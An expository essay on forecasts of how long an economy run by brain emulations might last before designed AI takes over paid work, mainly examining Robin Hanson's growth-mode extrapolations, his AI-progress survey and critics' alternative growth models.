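# How long an era of brain emulations would last before designed AI takes over

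## Emulations, designed AI and the time between them

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would scan a particular human brain in fine detail and run a computer model of it that behaves as the original would. The resulting software mind is called an emulation, or "em" in the economist Robin Hanson's shorthand. Nobody has emulated a human brain yet. If emulations arrived before human-level AI built by other means, they might come to do most of the world's paid work and keep doing it until designed AI could do it better or more cheaply. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) guessed that this period might last only a year or two of calendar time, though an emulation running much faster than a human brain could experience centuries in that time.

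### Scan, model and running copy

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, divided the project into three capabilities: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan as a software model, and simulating that model on a computer. Bostrom later described the procedure in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and pass the slices through an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would then map the connections between the neurons. The map would not show how each neuron responds to the signals it receives, so programmers would add mathematical models of the various types of neuron. The emulation would then run on a large computer, with a simulated body and perhaps a simulated world.

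Emulating a brain does not require anyone to know how it produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that an emulator needs only the low-level facts about a brain and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment. Similarly, an emulator for an old computer imitates the processor and memory, and can then run the old programs even if its programmer does not understand them. For brains, this approach works only if there is a level of detail below which the finer workings no longer affect behaviour, except as a kind of noise. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation and accept that emulation is infeasible without it. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind their roadmap, most of the experts placed the level between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

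Unlike an imitation, an emulation reproduces the causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

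Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible degrees of success in brain emulation, from a list of brain parts up to a copy that is conscious and counts as the same person. Economic forecasts only have to assume a copy that can do everything required by some job humans normally do. Whether the copy has experiences, or is in any deep sense the person who was scanned, matters very little for output, though it matters a great deal for ethics.

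### Designed AI and neuromorphic AI

Designed AI is AI that people build by engineering or machine training, without copying a particular brain. Today's large language models are designed AI, even though they learn from human writing. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares this route with emulation and with neuromorphic AI, which borrows mechanisms from the brain without reproducing any one person's. According to Eth, the two brain-based routes need different kinds of neuroscience. Neuromorphic engineers have to understand what a piece of brain circuitry does so that they can rebuild the useful part, while emulation requires detailed knowledge of the brain and more computing power to run all that detail.

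The boundary between emulations and designed AI is not sharp. Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between them. Bostrom thinks that emulation research would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind. The boundary matters less for dating the end of an emulation era. A neuromorphic system that took over the work of emulations would end the era just as any other designed AI would, because it would not be copied from a person.

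Eth expects designed AI to take over even if emulations are already as capable as people and much faster, because the architecture of the human brain limits what an emulation can become, and designed AI is free of that limit. Hanson agrees that emulations have this limit, at least in the early period. He assumes that brains are so complex and so poorly understood that nobody could usefully change an emulated one beyond a limited set of tweaks.

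### Why copyable workers would change an economy

Each human worker takes about two decades to raise and train, but a firm that had trained one emulation could copy it a million times for the price of the hardware.

Slow growth in the workforce limits economic growth today. In a textbook model where capital earns a third of national income, doubling all machines and buildings with a fixed workforce raises output by only about 26 per cent (two to the power of one third). Doubling the workforce as well doubles output. Once factories can make the hardware that workers run on, labour can grow as fast as any other kind of capital, and the economy can double in the time factories take to duplicate themselves. In a passage quoted in IEET's *Next Big Thing*, Hanson argues of machines in general that when they can do almost all human tasks, human population growth no longer limits the economy, and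 simple growth models allow it to double in a month, a week or less.

The same abundance pushes wages down. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models two opposing effects. While machines do only some jobs, they raise the value of human labour by making people more productive in the rest. As machines take over more jobs, their substitution for human labour can dominate, and wages then fall along with the price of computers. Emulations would bring on that shift quickly. Hanson said in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that ordinary software differs so much from people that each can keep the jobs it does best, but an emulation is so similar to a person that if it is much better at any job, it is probably better at most.

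Hanson first sketched the resulting society in a 1994 article, *If Uploads Come First*, which already claims that replication would be cheap, wages would fall and total wealth would rise. *The Age of Em*, which he revised in 2018, is the fullest account. In it he assumes that emulations are cheap and then applies standard results from physics, economics and the other social sciences to one area of life after another.

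In the world he describes, emulations live in a few dense, hot cities and spend most of their time in virtual reality, both at work and outside it. Most are copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the work, and most are short-lived, ending or retiring when they finish a task. Almost all wages fall to within a factor of about four of the cost of renting the hardware. The economy doubles every few weeks, more from added inputs than from innovation. Humans can no longer earn a living by working, but as a group they grow rich from what they own.

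Much of this depends on open competition. Hanson usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He grants that strong global coordination to restrict copying could keep wages up, but he thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. He also assumes that designed AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. Without a gap like this, there would be no substantial period of demand for emulated labour.

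### When the era starts and when it ends

The emulation era is the period from when emulations do most paid work until designed AI does. It could start well after the first successful emulation. As Eth points out, running an emulation would first have to become cheaper than human labour for most jobs, without designed or neuromorphic AI overtaking emulations in the meantime. How abrupt the transition to this era is may depend on which of the required technologies arrives last. Hanson expects a broad transition that people see coming if computing power arrives last, and a narrow one that surprises them if the modelling of brain cells does.

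He told MIT IDE that the change could happen within five years, which is short for an economic revolution but longer than the era he thinks might follow. If the change took five years and the era after it lasted two, a forecaster who counted from the first working emulation would report seven years, while one who counted from the end of the change would report two, even if they agreed on when every event happened.

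The end is harder to fix, because three different events could mark it:

- **Parity:** designed AI first matches emulations in ability. Hanson uses this milestone when he argues that the emulation economy would double many times before human-level AI software appeared.
- **Majority of paid work:** designed AI does more of the economy's paid work than emulations do. The definition above uses this event.
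- **A new growth rate:** the economy starts to double much faster again, as it did after the arrival of farming and of industry. Hanson's figure of a year or two refers to this event. He told MIT IDE that he did not know what would come next, so the figure is not in itself a forecast of when designed AI would arrive.

These dates can be far apart, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose designed AI matches emulations twelve months into the era but costs ten times as much to run, and its relative cost halves every three months. It becomes as cheap as emulations after a little over three halvings, or about ten months, so employers have no reason to switch wholesale before month 22. If the switch takes two more months, designed AI has most of the paid work in month 24, a year after it matched emulations.

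Growth could have sped up in month 15 without designed AI, if the emulations had found a faster way to build factories. And if the speed of building hardware limits economic growth, replacing emulations with designed AI of similar cost leaves the economy's doubling time roughly unchanged.

Designed AI could also take over most of the paid work before it reaches parity with emulations, by doing the high-volume jobs while emulations remain better at the rest. A forecast of "the end of the em era" therefore means little unless its author specifies which event it dates.

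### Measuring the era

The length of the era also depends on the unit. Objective time is calendar time. Subjective time is the time an emulation experiences, which equals objective time multiplied by the emulation's speed relative to a human. The number of economic doublings is objective time divided by the doubling time, the period in which the world economy doubles.

If the economy doubled every month, an era of twelve doublings would last one calendar year. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson considers typical, would experience that year as 1,000 years. The economy would end the year 4,096 (2^12) times as large as it began.

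The three measures can change independently. If the economy doubled every two weeks, the same twelve doublings would take 24 weeks, or about 460 subjective years at the same emulation speed. If the doubling time stayed at a month and the emulations ran ten times faster, the era would last 10,000 subjective years but still one calendar year.

The era would also have no single subjective length, because emulations would run at many speeds. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. A retired emulation running at a thousandth of human speed would experience a year as about nine hours.

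Hanson gives a long-lasting emulation a useful career of perhaps a subjective century, which takes about five weeks of objective time at 1,000 times human speed. The monthly doubling that looks explosive from outside would take 83 years from such a worker's point of view, most of a career. The twelve-month delay between parity and takeover in the invented case above would last a thousand subjective years, which is about ten of these careers in a row rather than one emulation's life.

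Which measure matters depends on the question. A parliament of biological humans would have the calendar year to respond, and a physical experiment that takes a month would still take a month. Emulated researchers would have the thousand subjective years for problems they can solve by thinking alone. The number of doublings indicates how much the economy could build during the era.

### What the forecasts take for granted

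Every forecast of the era's length assumes that emulations arrive before designed AI. Hanson's book explicitly describes the world that follows if emulations are the first cheap human-level AI. If designed AI reaches human level first, the era as defined here may never begin. This is a real possibility, since the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "likely a few decades away".

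Forecasters who accept the condition use different kinds of evidence. Some extrapolate from the history of economic growth, some look at how far AI research has come and how fast it is progressing, and others model how much emulated researchers would speed up that research. There are also arguments about whether designed AI would displace emulations suddenly or job by job. Engineering estimates of scanning, modelling and computing costs bear on the condition itself, since they suggest when emulations could arrive and what the first ones would cost to run.

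## Estimates from the history of economic growth

Hanson reached his figure of a year or two by treating the emulation economy as the next in a historical series of economies. The hunting and farming economies each doubled fewer than ten times before a faster-growing one replaced them. If an emulation economy doubled a similar number of times, it would last for that number multiplied by its doubling time. Hanson gave MIT IDE only the result, but he had published estimates of both quantities years earlier.

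### World output as a sequence of growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes two million years of economic history as a few long periods of steady growth. Most of its data came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had estimated past world output from population estimates. De Long assumed a simple relation between population growth and output per person, which seems to hold for people living near subsistence. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures, which were speculations from forty years earlier, with newer estimates of about 10,000 people around two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. The finished series had 54 data points.

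Hanson's first model adds several exponential curves, each with its own fixed doubling time. A slow curve with a high starting value makes up nearly all of the total at first. A faster curve starts out negligible, overtakes the slow one, and then sets the growth rate of the whole economy. Four curves fitted the data with an average error of 1.8 per cent. Three match hunting, farming and industry, while the fourth doubles every 58 years and matches no familiar era. Hanson suspected it was there only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt.

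His second model therefore replaces the sum with a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) formula, which economists normally use to describe how easily one input to production can replace another. It combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When *a* is 1, the formula is the plain sum of x and y. The growth rate of the total is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. If *a* is large, the weight shifts to the new mode almost as soon as that mode becomes the bigger one. If *a* is close to zero, the weight shifts slowly, and the transition can take centuries. Hanson's fit gave a sharp switch to farming, with *a* at 2.4, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. The change to industry was very gradual, with *a* at 0.094. With this formula, three modes were enough, and the average error was 1.7 per cent.

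| Mode | Doubling time (sum) | Doublings of output (sum) | Doubling time (CES) | Doublings of output (CES) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 8.7 | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 860 years | 7.5 | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 3.2 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | more than 6.3 | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 |

For comparison, Hanson added the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about 16 times, once every 34 million years. He admitted that brain size does not translate directly into economic output.

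The CES fit gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, although the world economy was doubling only about every 15 years. Hanson explains the difference by arguing that the world was still switching from farming to industry. In this fit, the industrial mode does not outweigh the farming mode until 2020.

### How fast the next mode might be

To forecast the next doubling time, Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would resemble one of the earlier ones. In the CES fit, each mode grew roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before, if brain growth counts as the mode before hunting. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups gives 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The sum of exponentials gives a much wider range of estimates (0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years) because the unnamed mode splits the change from farming to industry into two smaller steps.

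Hanson preferred the CES fit, but his confidence varied. When he announced an early version in *Long-Run Growth Trends* in June 1998, he put the next doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he claimed only that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

He gave a simpler account in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. He counted nine doublings of the economy under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry. The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 60 times as fast as the farming economy. He wrote that a similar speed-up would shorten the world economy's doubling time from 15 years to "somewhere from a week to a month".

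Those inputs give a slower result. Dividing fifteen years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months. Starting instead from the 6.3 years of the CES fit gives 1.3 to 5.5 weeks, or roughly a week to a month. The forecast of very fast doubling therefore depends partly on a growth rate that the world economy has not yet reached.

In *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015), Hanson estimated that the economy would pass through the transition in less than a decade and then double every month or faster.

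### Multiplying the doublings by the doubling time

The table below multiplies Hanson's doubling times by three possible numbers of doublings: seven, as in farming; ten, as in industry up to 2008; and 16, as in the growth of brains. The resulting durations are not forecasts that Hanson published.

| Doubling time | 7 doublings | 10 doublings | 16 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 weeks (CES, fastest) | 9 weeks | 13 weeks | 21 weeks |
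| 2.3 weeks (CES, slowest) | 16 weeks | 23 weeks | 37 weeks |
| 1 month | 7 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 3 months (15 years divided by 60) | 21 months | 30 months | 4 years |
| 0.05 years (sum, fastest) | 4 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 4 years (sum, slowest) | 28 years | 40 years | 64 years |

With monthly doubling, the era lasts between 7 and 16 months. A two-year era would need either 24 doublings, more than any earlier mode has had, or a longer doubling time. If the era has ten doublings and lasts one to two years, the economy doubles every five to ten weeks. "A year or two" is a reasonable summary of the middle of the table, but the same method also gives estimates of two months and six decades.

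Hanson multiplied a doubling time by a number of doublings to show that even a slow new growth mode would be short by historical standards. If the economy doubled every two years for twenty doublings, the mode would end after forty years.

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson says only that there might be some unknown reason why different economies double a similar number of times. His earlier paper suggests that this happens because a larger economy gets more chances to discover a faster way of growing, so the discovery tends to come when the economy reaches a certain size.

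If chances to discover the next growth mode arrive at a rate *kY*, where *Y* is output and *k* is a constant, an economy growing at rate *g* can expect its first discovery when *Y* is about *g/k*. The previous economy, growing at a slower rate *g₀*, would have made its discovery at about *g₀/k*. Output therefore grows by a factor of about *g/g₀* during the new mode, so a mode 200 times as fast as the last one multiplies output by about 200, which takes between seven and eight doublings. Farming fits this well. In the CES fit, its speed-up over hunting implies 7.9 doublings, and it lasted for 7.6. Industry fits less well, because its speed-up implies 7.2 doublings and it has had more than 9.2 so far. If the rule held for emulations, a speed-up of 60 to 250 times would mean six to eight doublings, or six to eight months at one doubling a month.

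The number of doublings in an era also depends on when the count begins. In the IEEE Spectrum version, if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first visible change, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. A million-fold increase is about 20 doublings, more than hunting or farming had in total. The emulation era might end before growth reached full speed if those doublings count toward it, but would still have all its doublings ahead if they count as part of the transition. In the CES fit, doublings during the transition count toward the industrial era, which has more than nine by 2000, twenty years before the industrial mode outweighs the farming one.

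### Why an emulation economy might double every month

The historical pattern does not explain how any economy could double in a month. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* offers a mechanism, but its main estimate is much slower. Hanson starts with a standard production equation:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Here *A* is general technology, *L* is labour, *K* is ordinary capital and *M* is computers. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. He then lets machines work as labourers, so *L* is the number of humans plus machine workers. Once machine workers are cheap enough to be worth building, wages fall as fast as the price of computers.

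If general technology improves at rate *a*, the human population grows at rate *h* and computer prices fall at rate *p*, the steady growth rates are:

- before machine workers: (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)
- after machine workers: (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson chose cautious values: 0.25 for α, 0.5 for β, 0.02 for γ, 1 per cent for *a*, 1.5 per cent for *h*, and computer prices that halve every two years. Before machine workers, the economy grows at a rate of 4.3 per cent a year and doubles in 16 years. Afterwards, it grows at a rate of 45 per cent a year and doubles in 18 months. The top of the fraction rises because falling computer prices make labour cheaper too. The bottom shrinks from 0.48 to 0.23 because labour no longer limits the return on everything else.

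Small changes to the assumptions greatly change the doubling time. Raising the exponents by a fifth cuts it to less than six months. If customers still insist on human workers for some services, leaving human labour with an exponent of 0.05, it rises to 27 months. In another version of Hanson's model, technology improves with production experience. Lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 in that version cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, the model has no steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating.

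With the cautious values, ten doublings would take 15 years. For the economy to double every month, computer prices would have to halve about every five weeks instead of every two years. Hanson gives some reasons in IEEE Spectrum to expect faster progress than at present. As the economy speeds up, more people and money go into improving computers, so their performance improves faster. He also thinks the ability to make workers as quickly as firms need them could by itself double or quadruple growth rates.

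His model assumes that new capital appears instantly, but real factories take time to build other factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast an economy could grow with current production methods if its plants ran almost continuously. With realistic stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling, the economy would double in about 0.82 years. If no plant ever stopped, it would double in 0.5 years. Ten doublings at these rates would take about five to eight years.

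*The industrial explosion*, an essay on self-replicating robots, reaches a similar estimate by a different method. With current physical technology and plenty of cheap mental labour, the number of robots might double in about a year. Forethought, the research group that published it, expects the doubling time to eventually fall to weeks or even days as technologies such as nanotechnology mature.

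Monthly doubling is more plausible late in an emulation era than at its start, because emulated engineers would first have to redesign the machines that make machines, and the economy would grow more slowly while they did. Even three early doublings at ten months each would take two and a half years, longer than the entire era Hanson predicts.

### What the method does not say about the ending

Counting doublings gives a date for the end of a growth mode but not a cause, which is why Hanson could not tell MIT IDE what would come next. Designed AI could end the mode, but so could physical limits, which Hanson thought the economy would reach after at most a few decades of fast growth. If physical limits ended it, emulations could keep doing most of the paid work for as long as designed AI did not replace them.

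In the blog post *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, Hanson looked for clues about what would follow the era of emulations. He noticed that a pair of innovations, one in calculating and one in communicating, appeared somewhere in the middle of each past era. Foragers developed reasoning and language, farmers developed mathematics and writing, and industrial societies developed computers and electronic communication. None of these changed the growth rate at the time, but each pair seems to have been necessary for the next era.

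By analogy, Hanson suggests that emulations might produce two innovations of their own. One is a better language for expressing brain states, which would let emulations share thoughts and use extra hardware to think. The other is a descendant of prediction markets that pools beliefs on many subjects at once. Neither is a designed mind that replaces emulations, although the brain-state language might lead towards one. He calls all this crude speculation from three data points.

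In a 2023 passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson restated the forecast for AI in general. He expects a transition lasting roughly a decade at some point in the next few centuries, after which the economy may double every few months or faster. He thinks AI is the likely cause, whether it consists of emulations or of minds less like ours, and that another transition might follow within a year or two.

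The method's weakness is clearer in this version, because the forecast is the same whether emulations or designed AI cause the first transition. It therefore cannot depend on how hard designed AI is to build or on how much emulated researchers would help. If designed AI caused the first transition, there would be no emulation era, yet the historical pattern would still predict a new growth mode within a year or two. Hanson's separate ten-month calculation, which starts from the pace of AI research, does depend on how hard designed AI is to build.

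*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that Hanson never says when a trend of this kind applies. Nobody would use the length of past economic transitions to predict what a huge nuclear bomb would do to New York, because the physics of the explosion is a better guide. The essay argues that forecasts about AI should likewise be based on what such systems could do. Hanson replied in the comments that his critic offered no other basis for estimating rates of change and appealed only to uncertainty. He has a point about rates, but there are other ways to estimate when designed AI would overtake emulations, and they use evidence about AI that the growth record lacks.

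### How much a few transitions can support

The historical record contains two transitions between kinds of economy, or three if the change from brain growth to hunting counts. Two observations are weak evidence about a third. If the 250-fold and 60-fold speed-ups are random draws from a single bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, the standard formula for predicting another draw gives an 80 per cent range from about 3-fold to about 5,500-fold. Starting from a 15-year doubling time, that range implies a next doubling time of between one day and five and a half years. The CES fit's range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks looks precise only because three past values happen to lie close together.

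Holden Karnofsky comes to a similar view in *A note on historical economic growth*. He sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern in their timing or in how much faster each one is than the last. He still finds Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess about what happens if they do follow one.

The modeller also chooses where one era ends and the next begins. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, Hanson puts the length of the farming era at 7 to 10 millennia and the industrial era at 16 to 24 decades, "depending on how you count". The industrial range equals about 11 to 16 doublings at one every 15 years. Including the unnamed 58-year mode matters even more, since it moves the slowest forecast for the next doubling from weeks to years.

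Hanson tested his two models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with what happened next. The sum of exponentials forecast 35-fold growth in output during the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES model, which he preferred, forecast only 22-fold growth because it put the transition to industry around 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed, and Hanson concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than dates. An estimate of the era's length needs both, because the number of doublings determines the date of the next transition.

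Growth since 2000 provides a second test of the CES fit, which implies that the world economy should have doubled about every 13 years on average between 2000 and 2019, as the industrial mode took over. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that the economy took all 19 years to double once. The evidence for an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, and for the forecasts of a two-week doubling time that follow from it, is weaker than when Hanson published.

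### Smooth acceleration instead of separate eras

Some researchers think that there were no distinct eras of steady growth. Paul Christiano, in *Hyperbolic growth*, uses another of De Long's series to list how long each doubling of world output has taken since AD 1. The first took about 1,000 years, and the next seven took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. He reads this as gradual acceleration. Measured in doublings rather than years, about half of history falls within the rapid changes that people call the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The last doublings in his list are slower, at 20 years or more, but he expects growth to speed up again eventually.

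The simplest equation for this pattern makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s · Y^B

If *B* is zero, growth is exponential and the doubling time is fixed. If *B* is above zero, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that each doubling is faster than the last and output reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC, so every doubling of the economy shortens the next by about a third. He added random shocks to the equation to allow for plagues and lucky inventions, and most of the historical data then fell near the middle of the range of simulated histories. The median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman takes this as a sign that the economy is unstable and could grow explosively or collapse, not as a literal forecast.

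Hanson had tried a hyperbolic curve too, but rejected it because its average error was 10 per cent, against less than 2 per cent for his own models. But his models each have eight adjustable numbers, compared with three for a simple hyperbolic curve, so they were bound to fit more closely. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Roodman complains that people in this debate, including Hanson in his paper, rarely measure fit systematically. He also points out that Hanson's eras add up to something close to hyperbolic growth. If each era is about a hundred times shorter than the one before, even an endless series of eras would soon reach a finite end date, as hyperbolic growth does.

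The hyperbolic model does not fit the last two centuries well. In a plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, Roodman describes fitting it to the data before each date and comparing its forecasts with actual output. Output was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913, but since 1990 it has been persistently low relative to the forecasts. This is roughly what one would expect if industry were a separate mode, with a sudden speed-up followed by steady growth. Defenders of separate modes can add that industrialisation reached different countries at different times, so world output would look smooth even if the change was sharp in each place.

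The date at which extrapolated growth becomes infinite also depends on the period used. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found that extrapolating from growth between about AD 1 and 500 gives a date between 1700 and 2000, while extrapolating from growth between 500 and 1000 gives a date around 2100.

The early data may be too poor to decide between the two models. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced one widely used set of population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He thinks a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration does. A single change would leave forecasters no series of changes to extrapolate from. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, studied productivity instead of total output and found that it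 grew linearly, with the slope increasing around 1650, 1830 and 1930. His results support occasional breaks but not steady exponential growth between them.

A report by Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy offers an explanation for both the long acceleration of growth and its recent steadiness. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. This feedback loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Growth in the leading economies has been roughly constant since about 1900. If AI systems could do the work of people, including research, more output could once again create more workers and more ideas. Davidson considers growth above 30 per cent a year by 2100 plausible but far from certain, partly because a few tasks that nobody can automate might limit growth.

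Emulations would restore this loop directly, since an emulation economy can turn output into more researchers by building hardware. On Davidson's account, growth should then keep accelerating rather than settle at one doubling a month. With Roodman's value of *B*, each doubling would take about a third less time than the one before. If the first took a month, the first eight would take about three months instead of eight. All further doublings, up to whatever physical limits apply, would add only a few more days.

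## Estimates from the pace of AI research

Hanson's other estimate of the era's length starts from the amount of research that designed AI still needs. He expected the economy to double about ten times between the arrival of emulations and the arrival of designed AI, which would take ten months at one doubling a month. He was answering readers who accepted that emulations might come first but expected designed AI to follow a few hours later, leaving no era worth studying.

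### From three centuries to ten months

Hanson expects AI to take two to four centuries to reach human ability in a typical subfield if research continues at its past pace. At today's rate, the economy doubles every 15 years, or twenty times in three centuries. If designed AI is halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, ten doublings remain.

He counts in doublings because he thinks today's economy grows mainly through innovation. On this view, output doubles only when people have, on average, doubled their abilities across all sectors. If AI research keeps its usual pace relative to innovation in other fields, it advances by the same amount in every doubling, however long the doubling takes. An economy that doubles every month instead of every 15 years grows 180 times as fast. AI research would speed up by the same factor, so 150 years of it would take ten months.

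Hanson gives the argument in words, but it amounts to a formula:

length = (D / 15 years) × (g / s) × T

- *D* is the remaining distance, the number of years designed AI would still need at the pre-emulation pace when emulations arrive.
- *g* is the number of times the emulation economy doubles for each step of innovation. One step is the amount of innovation that accompanies a doubling today.
- *s* is the relative speed-up of AI research, or how many steps it takes while other fields take one.
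- *T* is the doubling time of the emulation economy.

In Hanson's basic case, *D* is 150 years, *g* and *s* are both 1, and *T* is one month. His full range of two to four centuries gives an era of about 7 to 13 months. These estimates end at parity, so any delay before employers switch would make the era longer.

Hanson also says the ten doublings would last at least ten subjective centuries, because he expects a century-long career to fit into one doubling time. At 1,000 times human speed, ten months would last 833 subjective years, so ten centuries would require about 1,200 times human speed.

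### Studying emulated brains and making more of them

Researchers who could inspect an emulated brain and experiment on it might learn how to build designed AI sooner. Hanson doubts that this would even double the relative pace of AI research, because programmers often learn little from reading other people's tangled code, and a brain is likely to be even more tangled. If the pace did double, *s* would be 2 and five doublings would remain, so the era would last five months, or at least five subjective centuries.

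Growth by copying workers has the opposite effect, because it needs no new ideas. If half of growth comes from copying, the economy doubles twice for each step of innovation, so *g* is 2 and the ten remaining steps take twenty doublings, or twenty months. If three quarters of growth came from copying, the ten steps would take forty months.

If both adjustments are a factor of two, the result is again ten months. Hanson thinks the second adjustment is at least as large as the first, partly because AI progress depends on better computers. He expects hardware to improve more slowly relative to other technology in the coming decades, which would push *s* below 1.

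His model of growth with machine workers implies an even larger slowdown. With its cautious values, computer prices halve eight times during each 16-year doubling of today's economy, but less than once during each 18-month doubling afterwards. If AI progress depended on computer prices alone, 150 years of progress at today's pace would correspond to 75 halvings, which would take a hundred economic doublings instead of ten. This is an extreme case because better algorithms matter too, but slower hardware progress per doubling could easily outweigh what researchers learned from emulated brains.

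These estimates assume that *s* stays small. Some critics expect huge numbers of fast emulated researchers to make *s* so large that the era would last almost no time.

### Why the remaining distance matters most

Hanson's two adjustments vary the era's length from five to twenty months. Changing how far away designed AI is when emulations arrive can alter the length much more. If it were ten years away instead of 150, the formula would give two thirds of a doubling, or about twenty days. Hanson did not publish this figure, which comes from changing one number in his calculation. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience those twenty days as 55 years, about half of one career.

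The remaining distance is also hard to estimate because it is the difference between two uncertain dates. A fifty-year error in the forecast for either technology changes the result by more than three months. The distance is the only input that can rule out the era entirely, because it is negative if designed AI comes first.

The doubling time can change the calendar length just as much, and economists disagree about it. Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, argued at Econlib (2016) that political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks will always prevent the world economy from doubling in a year, let alone a month. If he is right, Hanson's formula gives a longer era, because slower growth also means slower AI research. An era of ten doublings would last more than ten years. Even if designed AI were only ten years away at today's pace of research when the era began, the era would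 last more than eight months.

But the doubling time does not affect how many doublings the era contains. With ten years of research left, the economy would not double before parity unless much of its growth came from copying. Hanson's claim that the era would be long enough for many careers and much cultural change therefore depends mainly on designed AI being very far away.

### Hanson's survey of AI researchers

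The estimate of two to four centuries comes from an informal survey that Hanson began in 2012. He had worked as an AI researcher at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993, and had just returned to a conference on uncertainty in AI to present a paper. The visit, he wrote in *AI Progress Estimate*, made him wonder how much of the distance to human ability the field had covered in twenty years. He guessed 5 to 10 per cent for probability-related work, with no noticeable acceleration, and a few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

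Over the next five years he put the question to researchers he met at conferences, talks and private events, and added their answers to the post. The table combines his notes with the list in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014).

| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few conference attendees | Probability-related AI | 5–10% | None |
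| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Less than 1% | Not given |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level already | Not given |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Less than 1% | Faster |
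| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
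| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Less than 0.5% | Not given |

Peter Norvig did not answer in the requested format when Hanson asked him in 2014. He said that speech recognition and machine translation had become usable in twenty years, but that answering deeper questions was still far off.

If a researcher reports that 5 per cent of the distance was covered in twenty years, the whole distance would take 400 years at that pace. At 10 per cent, it would take 200. In a talk about his book, Hanson used this calculation to turn the typical answers into "2 to 4 centuries". These totals include the twenty years already past.

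AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied the same method to every answer and found a median of 372 years from 2020. Melanie Mitchell's answer of 5 per cent progress in twenty years implies 400 years in total. Subtracting those twenty years and the eight between 2012 and 2020 leaves 372, the same as the median.

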